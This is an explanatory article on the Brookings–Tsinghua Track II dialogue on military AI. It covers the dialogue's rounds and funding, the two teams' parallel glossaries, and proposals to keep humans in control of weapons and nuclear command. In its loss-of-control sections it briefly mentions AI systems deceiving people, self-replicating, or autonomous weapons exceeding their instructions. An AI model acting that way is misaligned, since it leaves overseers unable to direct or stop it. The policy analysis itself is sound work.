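# The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

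## What is the dialogue, and how does it work?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a series of unofficial meetings at which American and Chinese experts discuss the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war and, more recently, the technology's wider dangers. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first meeting took place in October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, counted fourteen numbered rounds up to June 2026. Brookings uses AI and "national security" in its name for the project, while CISS uses AI and "international security". The meetings are closed, so outsiders rely on the participants' notices, articles and public appearances for information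 about them.

### Track I, Track II and the weapons at issue

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II means talks between experts and former officials, who do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything. David Edelman, a technology-policy scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former US official, takes part on the American side. He defended the practice in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Ryan Hass, director of Brookings' China centre. Edelman argued that experts can try out ideas about where the two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" and may adopt an idea, use part of it or reject it. He added that serving officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. In his view, the two countries talk out of mutual interest, with little role for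 trust.

Much of the dialogue concerns weapons. An AI-enabled weapons system is a weapon and its supporting equipment that use AI for some functions, such as helping to guide a missile. The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A weapon can therefore use a good deal of AI and still leave the choice of target to a person.

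The dialogue also covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. The order to launch is the last step in this process. AI could be used much earlier, for example to sort the sensor data behind a warning, and so influence a decision that a human still formally makes.

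### How it began

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described how the dialogue began at a public webinar in January 2025, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In July 2019, CISS organised a special session on AI and its governance at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum. After the session, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China and the founding chair of CISS, whether China and the United States could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round met in Beijing that October. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose foundation helps pay for the meetings, traced the dialogue to an earlier conversation he had with a senior leader he did not name, though the two accounts may both be true.

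Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, said that its founders feared an arms race. When one state invests in a new military technology, its rivals feel obliged to follow, and the build-up can end in a war that neither side wanted. Around 2018 this worry was new. AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of Go, a board game that many people had considered one of the hardest tasks for a machine, and people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race. The two governments trusted each other little and had hardly any contact on the subject, so each might easily misread what the other was building. Xiao Qian said that the Chinese side similarly wanted a channel of communication and enough mutual understanding to avoid misjudgement.

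Meserole also hoped that whatever the two powers agreed would spread to other countries. In his reading of nuclear history, useful norms developed between two states before the rest of the world adopted them. He granted that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways. One difference that matters for this hope is that AI came out of private companies and universities, and no state has a monopoly on it, as Edelman pointed out in 2026. An agreement between two governments therefore applies to developers only if those governments impose it. Both founders were also speaking five years after the event, and they had a recent success to point to. Two months earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

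### Who leads it, who pays and who takes part

Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, chaired the project in its first years. CISS (2022) lists two project leads under them: Hass for the American side and Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, for the Chinese side. Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration until 2023, later led the American delegation, and Xiao Qian became more prominent on the Chinese side.

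Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the dialogue, according to Hass and Kahl in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024). Minderoo is Forrest's charity, and CISS (2023) listed it as a co-host of the eighth round in Milan. Kahl told the webinar's audience that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo, while stressing Brookings' independence. Forrest has his own cause, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens", but the meeting topics CISS has reported do not obviously reflect it.

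Many participants have close ties to their governments. In April 2024, CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* named seventeen members of the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels who had worked at the armed forces' National Defense University. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". It does not name Zhu Qichao, although he had helped close the Milan round six months earlier. Besides Kahl and Edelman, the American participants have included a researcher from the US National Defense University and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic, each of whom has moderated a session.

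The two institutes also keep their governments informed. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote that the organisers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. The governments keep their deniability because no official has to answer for what an expert proposes. But they can follow the discussion closely, and participants who know that observers are present may speak with them in mind.

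### The rounds

CISS has posted a notice after most rounds. Those notices, together with the article by Hass and Kahl for the exact date of the ninth, give this calendar:

| Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich |
| 3 | 31 October 2020 | online |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | online |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | online |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | online |
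| 7 | between April 2022 and September 2023 | – |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich |

In January 2025, Kahl counted eleven rounds, which matches the Chinese numbering. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even at the lowest point of relations, though 2022 and 2023 together had only three. Since meeting in Beijing, the teams have held every in-person round with a known venue in a third country. The February rounds in Munich take place around the annual Munich Security Conference, which brings many of the same people to the city. Attendance has grown from more than twenty team members at the fifth round to over forty at the fourteenth.

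The two teams met again in Geneva on 17 June 2026, just before a United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics. CISS (2026) called this an intersessional meeting, so it does not count as a fifteenth round.

A meeting in Thailand in May 2024 was probably part of a different series. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* described closed talks there between American and Chinese experts, at about the same time as the two governments' first official meeting on AI in Geneva. The topics overlapped with those of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, including autonomous weapons, definitions and the testing of military AI. But the article mentions neither Brookings nor Tsinghua, and CISS numbers its June meeting in Bali directly after its February meeting in Munich. The group in Thailand was also about to finalise standards for testing AI weapons and investigating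 accidents, a project that does not appear in CISS's account of the Bali meeting a month later. Several such series exist, including one run by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) and described in its *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025). The Thailand participants' comments to the press are therefore poor evidence about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

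### From weapons to loss of control

For about four years the agenda was mostly military. Xiao and Zhu listed target identification, compliance with international law, training data and system security among the early topics. At the fifth round, CISS reported, the participants discussed five hypothetical cases in which autonomy and AI led to escalation, and both sides held that safeguards must cover every stage of a weapon's life, from development to operation. At the sixth round, they discussed how armed forces should test AI systems before using them. They also held that agreement on rules for using lethal autonomous weapons had to come first, as the basis for discussing confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as notifications or a hotline, that make each side's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons.

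In Milan in 2023, participants discussed large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as one military scenario alongside drone swarms. By the Bali round, a whole session covered the prospects of AI companies, with Sellitto as one of its two speakers (CISS, 2024). The agenda changed more in Venice that October, where one session covered the catastrophic risks of advanced AI and another covered disinformation, and weapons came up mainly when participants asked what such risks would mean in an armed conflict (CISS, 2024). At the twelfth round, the teams compared vocabulary for AI risks, proposing twenty terms and defining nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

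"Loss of control", a situation in which humans can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, then became a central topic. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), the teams discussed it in Dubai, along with a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. They also played through two scenarios, one about threats from non-state actors and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently. According to CISS (2026), the teams returned to loss of control and misuse by non-state actors in the fourteenth round, and added biological security and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them.

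At the January 2025 webinar, Hass said that his Chinese colleagues had seemed more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities). Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said that current methods would not produce it, while Xiao Qian replied that experts in China were divided. Ten months later, both teams were nonetheless discussing how to keep control of advanced systems.

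Advances in AI explain part of the change, and convenience may explain some of the rest. Lu argued that common ground is easier to find on AI safety because it is more technical than the conduct of states, and Xiao and Zhu thought consensus was more feasible on civilian governance than on military security. The two governments can also discuss the threat from terrorists and criminals without accusing each other. Edelman said in Geneva that Chinese interlocutors had themselves raised the danger of rogue actors using AI for biological attacks. AI and nuclear weapons, the hardest military subject, still came up in both Dubai and Munich.

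### Inside the meetings

The organisers settle venues, topics and participants by consultation. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other written memos, and Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI fails. He reasoned that if one side believes the other does not understand the weaknesses of AI and will rush unsafe systems into service, it has a motive to cut corners too. A memo showing that the other side understands the problem well weakens that motive, at least among those who read it.

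The teams then moved on to war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, started with simple hypothetical cases meant to draw people away from their prepared scripts. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident in the story. When the teams later met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side and had them deal with an AI error during a conventional war. The two teams have also taken turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found their choice of subjects informative because it showed what each team feared most. Lu recalled that almost everyone who played insisted on keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each action.

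Meserole gave some of the credit to dinners and side conversations, which built personal ties before the pandemic forced the talks online. It is the participants' own judgement that these methods create trust. Schneider called her account of the games "pretty optimistic" and added that the games had also exposed disagreements and misperceptions. Xiao Qian admitted that each new set of sanctions made the talks harder, and Hass described progress over seven years as "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing.

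### What becomes public

The dialogue was originally designed to be secret, to take pressure off the conversation. Experts from both institutes presented first results at a Tsinghua forum on 18 December 2020, fourteen months after the opening round, although Meserole remembered a few years going by before the teams published anything. At the fifth round, some participants pressed for more openness so that the public would understand the risks of military AI. A working group on terminology, which CISS dates to the seventh round, later produced the published glossaries.

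The two sides publish most of this output separately. The CISS volume of June 2026 draws on the dialogue, but each of its five essays is signed by one Chinese participant. Fu Ying has also described the project's aims under her own name, in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. On the American side, Hass, Kahl and their colleagues have written their own articles. Neither side's publications commit the other to anything.

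The discussions are closed to the public. CISS's notices name the moderators and main speakers but not the official observers, and they summarize the talks in phrases such as "both sides believed" without attributing arguments to individuals. They show that the teams discussed a subject and found some agreement on it, but not who objected or how much each side conceded to reach it.

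## What have the two teams agreed on, and do they mean the same by it?

The dialogue's two chairs published its first results in December 2020 in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). Their separate essays cover the first three rounds and do not always report the same agreements.

Allen listed four topics the teams had discussed. The first was whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, including "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them. The second was proportionality and human oversight as ways to prevent unintended escalation. The third was whether some data should be off limits for training weapons, and whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data, for example by making a machine mistake civilian targets for military ones. The fourth was what part the two countries should play in building international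 norms.

According to Allen, both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction (attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality. They also affirmed that developers and operators should be trained in the law and responsible for following it, that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue. They worried that machine-learning systems fail in unexpected ways and act fast enough to escalate a conflict, and they called for more testing and for research into AI that is easier to understand.

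### Regulation or a ban

Fu Ying acknowledged that some experts want a blanket ban on weapons that can identify and kill people on their own. She objected on practical grounds, arguing that states would struggle to agree on a ban, that any negotiations would drag on, and that the militarization of AI was "all but inevitable" at the current rate of development. She therefore preferred to hold AI weapons to existing international law.

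This argument is about feasibility, so it doesn't affect the moral case for a ban. It is also in tension with her view of the technology. She doubted that current AI could reliably spare civilians and wrote that AI weapons can hardly tell which attacks are necessary or proportionate. If she was right, a strict reading of existing law would prohibit the use of many of these weapons unless a person makes those judgements.

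The Chinese experts therefore wanted to set a threshold for human involvement. They proposed grading weapons in five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu Ying suggested that clear levels would make it easier to establish what humans must do in each case. She did not explain where one level ends and the next begins, which is the difficult part. Allen's essay does not mention the scale. In their 2024 glossary, the Chinese experts sorted autonomous weapons into two classes instead.

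### Why the teams wrote two glossaries

"Oversight or control" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person watches a screen and can press an abort button. Experts from both countries could agree to the phrase with different weapons in mind.

Proportionality was also ambiguous. Fu Ying based it on the United Nations Charter and took it to mean that a state defending itself must keep its use of force in line with the seriousness of the attack. Allen paired it with distinction, as lawyers do when they mean that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Fu Ying also warned against excessive harm to civilians, so the teams may have had both rules in mind, but a weapons designer would still need to know which one applied.

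Colin Kahl told the Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the teams had noticed early how much the lack of shared definitions limited them. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the dialogue through its terminology group in 2023, described the same problem with the word "risk". Everyone agreed that states should manage the risks of AI, but it was unclear what those risks were. Some of them were old cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

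The group first planned a comprehensive manual of terms drawn from both sides' official documents. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and CISS reported in April 2024 that 25 had achieved "joint interpretation". But the teams then published two parallel glossaries, which Brookings (2024) said would give each side a precise understanding of what the other means. A single text would also have been hard to write. Each team relied on its own government's documents where it could, and unofficial experts cannot merge a Pentagon directive with a Chinese diplomatic paper without departing from both.

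The American glossary appeared on 30 August 2024. Its Chinese counterpart is CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Each has 26 entries, in the same order and under nearly identical headings, so the teams had evidently agreed on which terms to define before each wrote its own definitions. The Americans added nine terms on 15 March 2025, and CISS released a first report on AI risk terms a week later.

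Li Qiang, a specialist in military law on the Chinese team, wrote CISS's next glossary report, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). CISS posted it on 20 January 2026, the same day the Americans added another term to their list. That term was most probably "loss of control", the only one Li's report covers.

Some entries match closely. Both teams describe an unmanned system in almost the same words, as an electro-mechanical system that carries out missions with no operator on board. For other terms, one side had no equivalent. An American "decision point" is a place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The closest Chinese concept the experts could offer was "decision-making", in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends and decides what the troops will do.

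### Autonomous weapons

The American experts took their definition of an autonomous weapon system from the Pentagon's directive on the subject. Under the directive, a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises and can override it. The definition covers only what the machine can do, not whether a particular weapon is lawful.

The Chinese experts drew on a working paper that China submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, which is about what states should permit. An "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has five traits:

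- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control during the entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond what humans predict.

An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, but it always remains under human control, allows people to intervene at any time and complies with the laws of war. China wants to prohibit "unacceptable" weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It argues that general bans could undermine legitimate self-defence, and that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern because the drone takes no part in killing.

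If a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, the prohibition would cover very few weapons. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few armed forces would want a weapon that they can neither predict nor stop. Some weapons would also fit neither class. For example, a munition that attacks only radar stations, does not learn and cannot be recalled after launch lacks two of the five traits, so it is not unacceptable. But it is not acceptable either, because nobody can intervene.

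### Meaningful human control

The American experts borrowed three conditions for this term from a 2015 think-tank paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use.

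The Chinese experts noted that "meaningful human control" comes from scholars and is not an official military term. They take it to mean that humans confirm what the weapon does at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, instead of relying on the machine alone.

The American conditions concern the quality of the human decision, whereas the Chinese ones concern its timing. Under the American definition, a well-informed officer could arguably decide once, at launch, and leave the choice of target to the weapon. Under the Chinese definition, somebody has to confirm the strike but might know very little about the target.

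The term dates from the original glossary of August 2024, since it is not among the ten that the Americans have added. The security researchers Jeong and Yeo were therefore mistaken when they claimed in *Preventing Blind Trust* (October 2025) that it was "notably absent" from the American side's terminology. Their complaint would fit Pentagon policy better, because the directive that the American experts quote calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

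Their article includes a useful test of the two definitions. Israeli operators, they wrote, reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target that an AI system called Lavender had generated during the war with Hamas. This could satisfy the Chinese wording because a person confirmed each target, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the American wording, since 20 seconds leaves little time to establish that an attack is lawful.

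The Chinese glossary is also less strict elsewhere. Under "chain of decision", the experts have the AI system both identify and confirm a target, which includes checking that the target is lawful. A later step is to review the machine's decision, but they do not specify that a human must do it.

### Loss of control

The American experts use "loss of control" to mean that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and they name misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. Li Qiang found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed that control is lost if a system fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

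The first part makes Li's definition broader. If a system pursues the wrong objective but its operators notice and can switch it off, Li would call this a loss of control. The Americans would not, because the operators can still direct the system. Li also includes cases in which extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans would normally call this misuse, since the system may be doing exactly what its user wants. If the two governments agreed to notify each other of loss-of-control incidents, officials using Li's definition would have many more to report.

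Li suggested that two tests from international law could help. Courts use them to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the act in question. By analogy, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon might have overall control of it, but would have effective control only if they ordered the particular strike.

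The analogy is more useful for assigning responsibility after an attack than for deciding whether anyone can still stop the machine, which is the main worry behind the term "loss of control." CISS reported that the teams were still clarifying this terminology at the fourteenth round, about three weeks after both sides had published.

### A drone that chooses its own target

Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to search an area for enemy tanks. The drone finds one and attacks it without requesting approval. A supervisor watches throughout and can call it off at any time.

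| Question | American definitions | Chinese definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drone an autonomous weapon? | Yes, an operator-supervised one | Yes, and an "acceptable" one if it is reliable and complies with the laws of war |
| Is it under meaningful human control? | Possibly, if the people involved know enough and the testing and training are sound | Apparently not, because nobody confirms the target before the strike |
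| It turns towards a bus and the supervisor stops it. Is this a loss of control? | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Jamming cuts the radio link and nobody can stop it. Is this a loss of control? | Yes | Yes |

The second row matters most for any agreement. If the two governments banned autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, the American side could keep this drone, while the Chinese side could reasonably call it illegal.

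The Chinese team's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. The team considers the drone acceptable because a human can always intervene, but says it lacks meaningful human control because no human confirms the strike. The team could remove the conflict by requiring confirmation for every acceptable weapon, but Americans would not call a weapon autonomous if a human had to approve its attacks.

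In the volume by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. He said the principle's definition and scope need further discussion.

### Strategic stability and catastrophe

The American experts define strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. The definition covers any kind of force, nuclear or conventional, but leaves out wars that begin by mistake, which the Americans treat under separate terms. One is "unintentional escalation", in which a state crosses a significant threshold without meaning to or without seeing it. Another is an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can arise when a technical failure starts a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop, or when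 governments can no longer tell which of their own actions would escalate the conflict.

Some Chinese scholars use a different concept of strategic stability. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (Ding and Jiang 2025), an article on how American military AI affects stability between the two countries, distinguishes crisis stability from arms-race stability. Crisis stability weakens when AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike or escalation more likely, and arms-race stability weakens when AI sets off an arms race or makes arsenals harder to assess. Two states that were arming quickly but had no reason to attack each other would be stable on the American definition but would lack arms-race stability. Neither Ding nor Jiang appears on CISS's published lists of the Chinese team, so the article is evidence of Chinese usage, not of the team's position.

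The American experts also define disaster numerically. They call a risk catastrophic if the event would permanently harm 20% or more of a country's people, or immediately disable 50% or more of its infrastructure or livable environment, even temporarily. An existential risk has the same thresholds for the whole world. The Americans cite a book on US defence planning in the 1960s, when officials used similar percentages to judge how much damage a retaliatory strike must threaten to deter the Soviet Union. It is not obvious that figures drawn from deterrence planning suit AI.

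The experts' definitions leave unclear what counts as permanent harm, how to measure half of a country's infrastructure and how long it must be out of use. Under a literal reading, a cyberattack that shut down most of a country's infrastructure for one day would qualify. An event that killed 60 million Americans might not, because 20% of the US population is about 68 million people. "Existential" usually refers to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but here it includes disasters that most of humanity would survive. The definitions also set no threshold for probability, so a government cannot use them to decide which risks deserve attention first.

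### The missing joint glossary

Jeong and Yeo also criticised the dialogue for not having finalised a mutually agreed glossary. They are right, although supporters have sometimes suggested otherwise. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a *China Daily* report on the webinar, wrote of a "shared glossary", and Andrew Forrest called it a common glossary.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the teams wanted. Dong Ting told the webinar that the teams were trying to understand why they define things differently, and gave meaningful human control as an example. Ryan Hass agreed that they were not looking for the lowest common denominator. By that standard the parallel texts have been useful, because without them nobody could have compared the two sides' answers about the drone.

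Xiao Qian hoped for more. She asked why China and the United States could not reach some consensus on a glossary of AI terms, when the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The criticism is fair when measured against what she hoped for.

The glossaries also do little to explain the differences that Dong Ting wanted to understand, because most entries are bare definitions. She offered a partial explanation in an article that CISS posted in September 2025, arguing that countries choose their terms strategically because nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents US technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China's description of AI safety as a "global public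 good" supports its argument that a few nations should not monopolise the governance of risk. If she is right, some of the differences reflect national interests, and better definitions would not remove them.

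## What rules for military AI have participants proposed, and could they work?

Members of both teams have co-written two papers that propose rules for military AI, although each author speaks only for their own part. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, described how AI could cause a military crisis, and Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian replied to her. The paper was out by 18 November 2025, two days after the Dubai round ended, when CISS reposted Xiao's reply (2025). Sisson wrote the other paper, published in September 2026, with Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. It deals mainly with cyberattacks and nuclear command.

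### How an AI crisis would unfold

Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis starts with either a technical failure or a government's use of AI. The failure might be an error that engineers can identify, an error in an opaque model, or a natural disturbance that distorts a signal. A government might use AI to disrupt or destroy something on purpose, or its forces might do so by accident or without authorisation.

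The other state then sees a machine act and suffers the effects, which can include civilian deaths and ruined infrastructure. It may try to limit the damage, fight the force it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it uses AI in its response, that system can fail too and make the crisis worse.

The harmed state sees the action and its effects but not how the action was initiated, so a malfunction and a deliberate attack may look the same. Xiao Qian raised this danger again in June 2026, warning in the volume by Xiao and colleagues that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

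### Which dangers come first

The two governments cannot regulate everything at once, so Sisson offered three ways to rank the dangers. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system might cause one, or start with the technology closest to military use. These methods can give opposite answers, as two invented failures with invented numbers show:

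| | A patrol drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship | A warning system reports a missile attack that is not happening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the next ten years | 20% | 5% |
| Seriousness, out of 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Probability × seriousness | 2 | 5 |
| Foreseeable scenarios | 6 | 2 |
| Years until ready for military use | 1 | 8 |

Multiplication ranks the false warning first. The other two methods rank the drone first, because it can go wrong in more ways and will enter service sooner. If the probability of a false warning were 1% instead of 5%, its score would fall to 1 and the drone would rank first on all three methods. Sisson acknowledged that there is no widely accepted way to estimate such probabilities. Counting scenarios is not much more reliable, since an analyst can raise the count by splitting one scenario into several.

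Sun thought maturity was the most practical measure, but warned that an "immature" technology might suddenly come into use. He suggested starting with systems that are nearly ready while monitoring the rest. In the example, he would start with the drone and monitor the warning system. This is workable, but governments may find it easier to accept limits on a system earlier, before their armed forces depend on it.

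Sisson did not claim that any of the methods is better than the others. In her closing comment, she explained that she wanted to give discussions a structure, since much of the debate is either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to guide them. The model is useful for that limited purpose. Two governments using it would have to say why they disagree, though it would not settle what they should regulate.

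### What Kahl, Sun and Xiao would add

Kahl's reply contains the most concrete proposals. He suggested that the two countries explore:

- a shared list of the ways military AI fails and the incidents that can result
- shared definitions of dangerous acts, such as "accidental/unauthorized disruption of function"
- an exchange of testing principles and procedures, but not of computer code
- notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, followed by reports on the safety lessons
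- standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects
- a promise not to fake or manipulate official communications with AI, and agreed ways to verify voices and texts
- a promise that a human will authorise any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime, for example when aircraft intercept each other
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3, in addition to the 2024 commitment on human control of nuclear weapons

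Most of these measures would make each side's conduct easier to understand. The three promises would restrict it.

Sun would let the degree of human control depend on the task. He wants a human in the loop or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Some reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually move to operating with no human in the loop, as long as they are reliable and people can later trace what they did.

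This makes sense for supply trucks, but it is riskier for reconnaissance, because a reconnaissance system's reports influence whom others kill. If nobody checks how the system sorts images, the officer who identifies the target is choosing from a machine's selection. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the volume by Xiao and colleagues, saw the same difficulty in strategic decisions generally. He argued that AI enters these decisions at so many points that the challenge goes well beyond who controls "the button". Sun's "on the loop" also seems too weak for an order to use nuclear weapons, because the machine would proceed if the supervisor did nothing.

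Sun also warned that in many systems humans provide only formal approval or symbolic oversight, with little real opportunity to intervene. He therefore wants human control to be demonstrable, though he did not explain how one country could demonstrate it to another. His proposed error log, which would record when a system's decisions depart sharply from what people expected, could provide some evidence, but only if a government were willing to show it to a rival.

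Xiao Qian doubted that technical measures would achieve much on their own, because the United States and China are stuck in a security dilemma. In such a dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself can leave every state less secure, as in the arms race that the dialogue's founders feared. Xiao gave the example of US export controls, which Washington presents as protection but Beijing sees as an attempt to hold back China's development. She concluded that rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward".

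Xiao also called for "red lines", by which she means sensitive areas in which the two countries cannot cooperate. She wants them to mark out these areas and then stop expanding them. Sun uses the term for military uses of AI that Sun wants the major powers to agree are off limits.

Kahl's Cold War examples count against making trust a precondition, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while each still regarded the other as its main enemy. Qi thinks the United States and China both want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, as well as to be safe. Reassurance might end the race if safety were their only aim, but more trust would not remove the wish for advantage.

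### Protecting nuclear command

*Advancing human control of military AI*, a Brookings paper by Sisson and Jiang, is narrower. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported its main proposals for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the victim might struggle to tell an accident from an order.

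Jiang proposed red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed protecting critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents. He wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. The two teams' glossaries define the term differently, which supports his concern.

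In an earlier policy brief, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025), Jiang suggested that both countries explore a commitment not to attack AI systems within each other's NC3, for example by corrupting their data. Together with Kahl's pledge, that makes four rules for protecting nuclear command, and they cover different attacks:

| Attack on the other side's NC3 | Kahl's pledge | Sisson's rule | Jiang's red line | Jiang's earlier commitment |
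|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system attacks without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it attacks AI systems |
| An officer orders an AI-enabled attack | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden if it attacks AI systems |
| Human hackers without AI corrupt the data of an AI warning system | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden |

Sisson's rule and Jiang's red line address machines that act without orders. This should be the easier part to agree on, since neither government wants its software to start a war.

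Kahl's pledge would require more, particularly from the United States. Jiang's brief describes a long-standing American strategy called "left of launch", which aims to disable enemy missiles before they are fired, including through cyberattacks on command and control. The pledge would forbid using AI for such attacks against China. American hackers could still carry them out without AI, so the pledge might not reassure Beijing much.

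### A defensive AI that looks like an attacker

According to Baptista and Chen, Jiang warned that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for humans to intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake this response for an attack and retaliate.

Suppose an American defensive system detects suspicious traffic, traces it to a server in China and disables the server, which also carries data for China's nuclear warning system. Chinese officers then see part of the warning system go offline.

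The best time to prevent the crisis is before the American system acts. Sisson's rule would require a human to approve a cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the Americans may regard the system's action as defence. The rule would therefore have to specify whether disabling a foreign server counts as an attack. One workable version might let AI block traffic on its own country's networks but require human approval before it acted on another country's.

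Jiang's red line has a different weakness here, because the software may not detect that the server is related to nuclear weapons. Jiang acknowledged this problem in his brief, noting that NC3 networks may be widely distributed and include many civilian and dual-use systems. He wanted the two sides to explore how to avoid attacking them by mistake. A list of servers to avoid would help, but it would also give the other side targets to attack in a war.

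Once the server is down, the Chinese officers know that something is wrong but not why. Kahl's definitions would let the Americans describe the event as an accidental or unauthorised disruption in words that both sides understand. The Americans could send the message over Jiang's hotline, and Kahl's verification procedures would help the Chinese officers confirm that it was genuine.

Qi would keep the channel's task small. It should help the two sides find out whether an anomaly is real, local or spreading, or whether somebody has faked it, and leave the question of blame for later. His template for a first message covers:

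- the time window
- the sector affected
- how confident the sender is about who was responsible
- any signs of deception
- the steps taken to contain the problem

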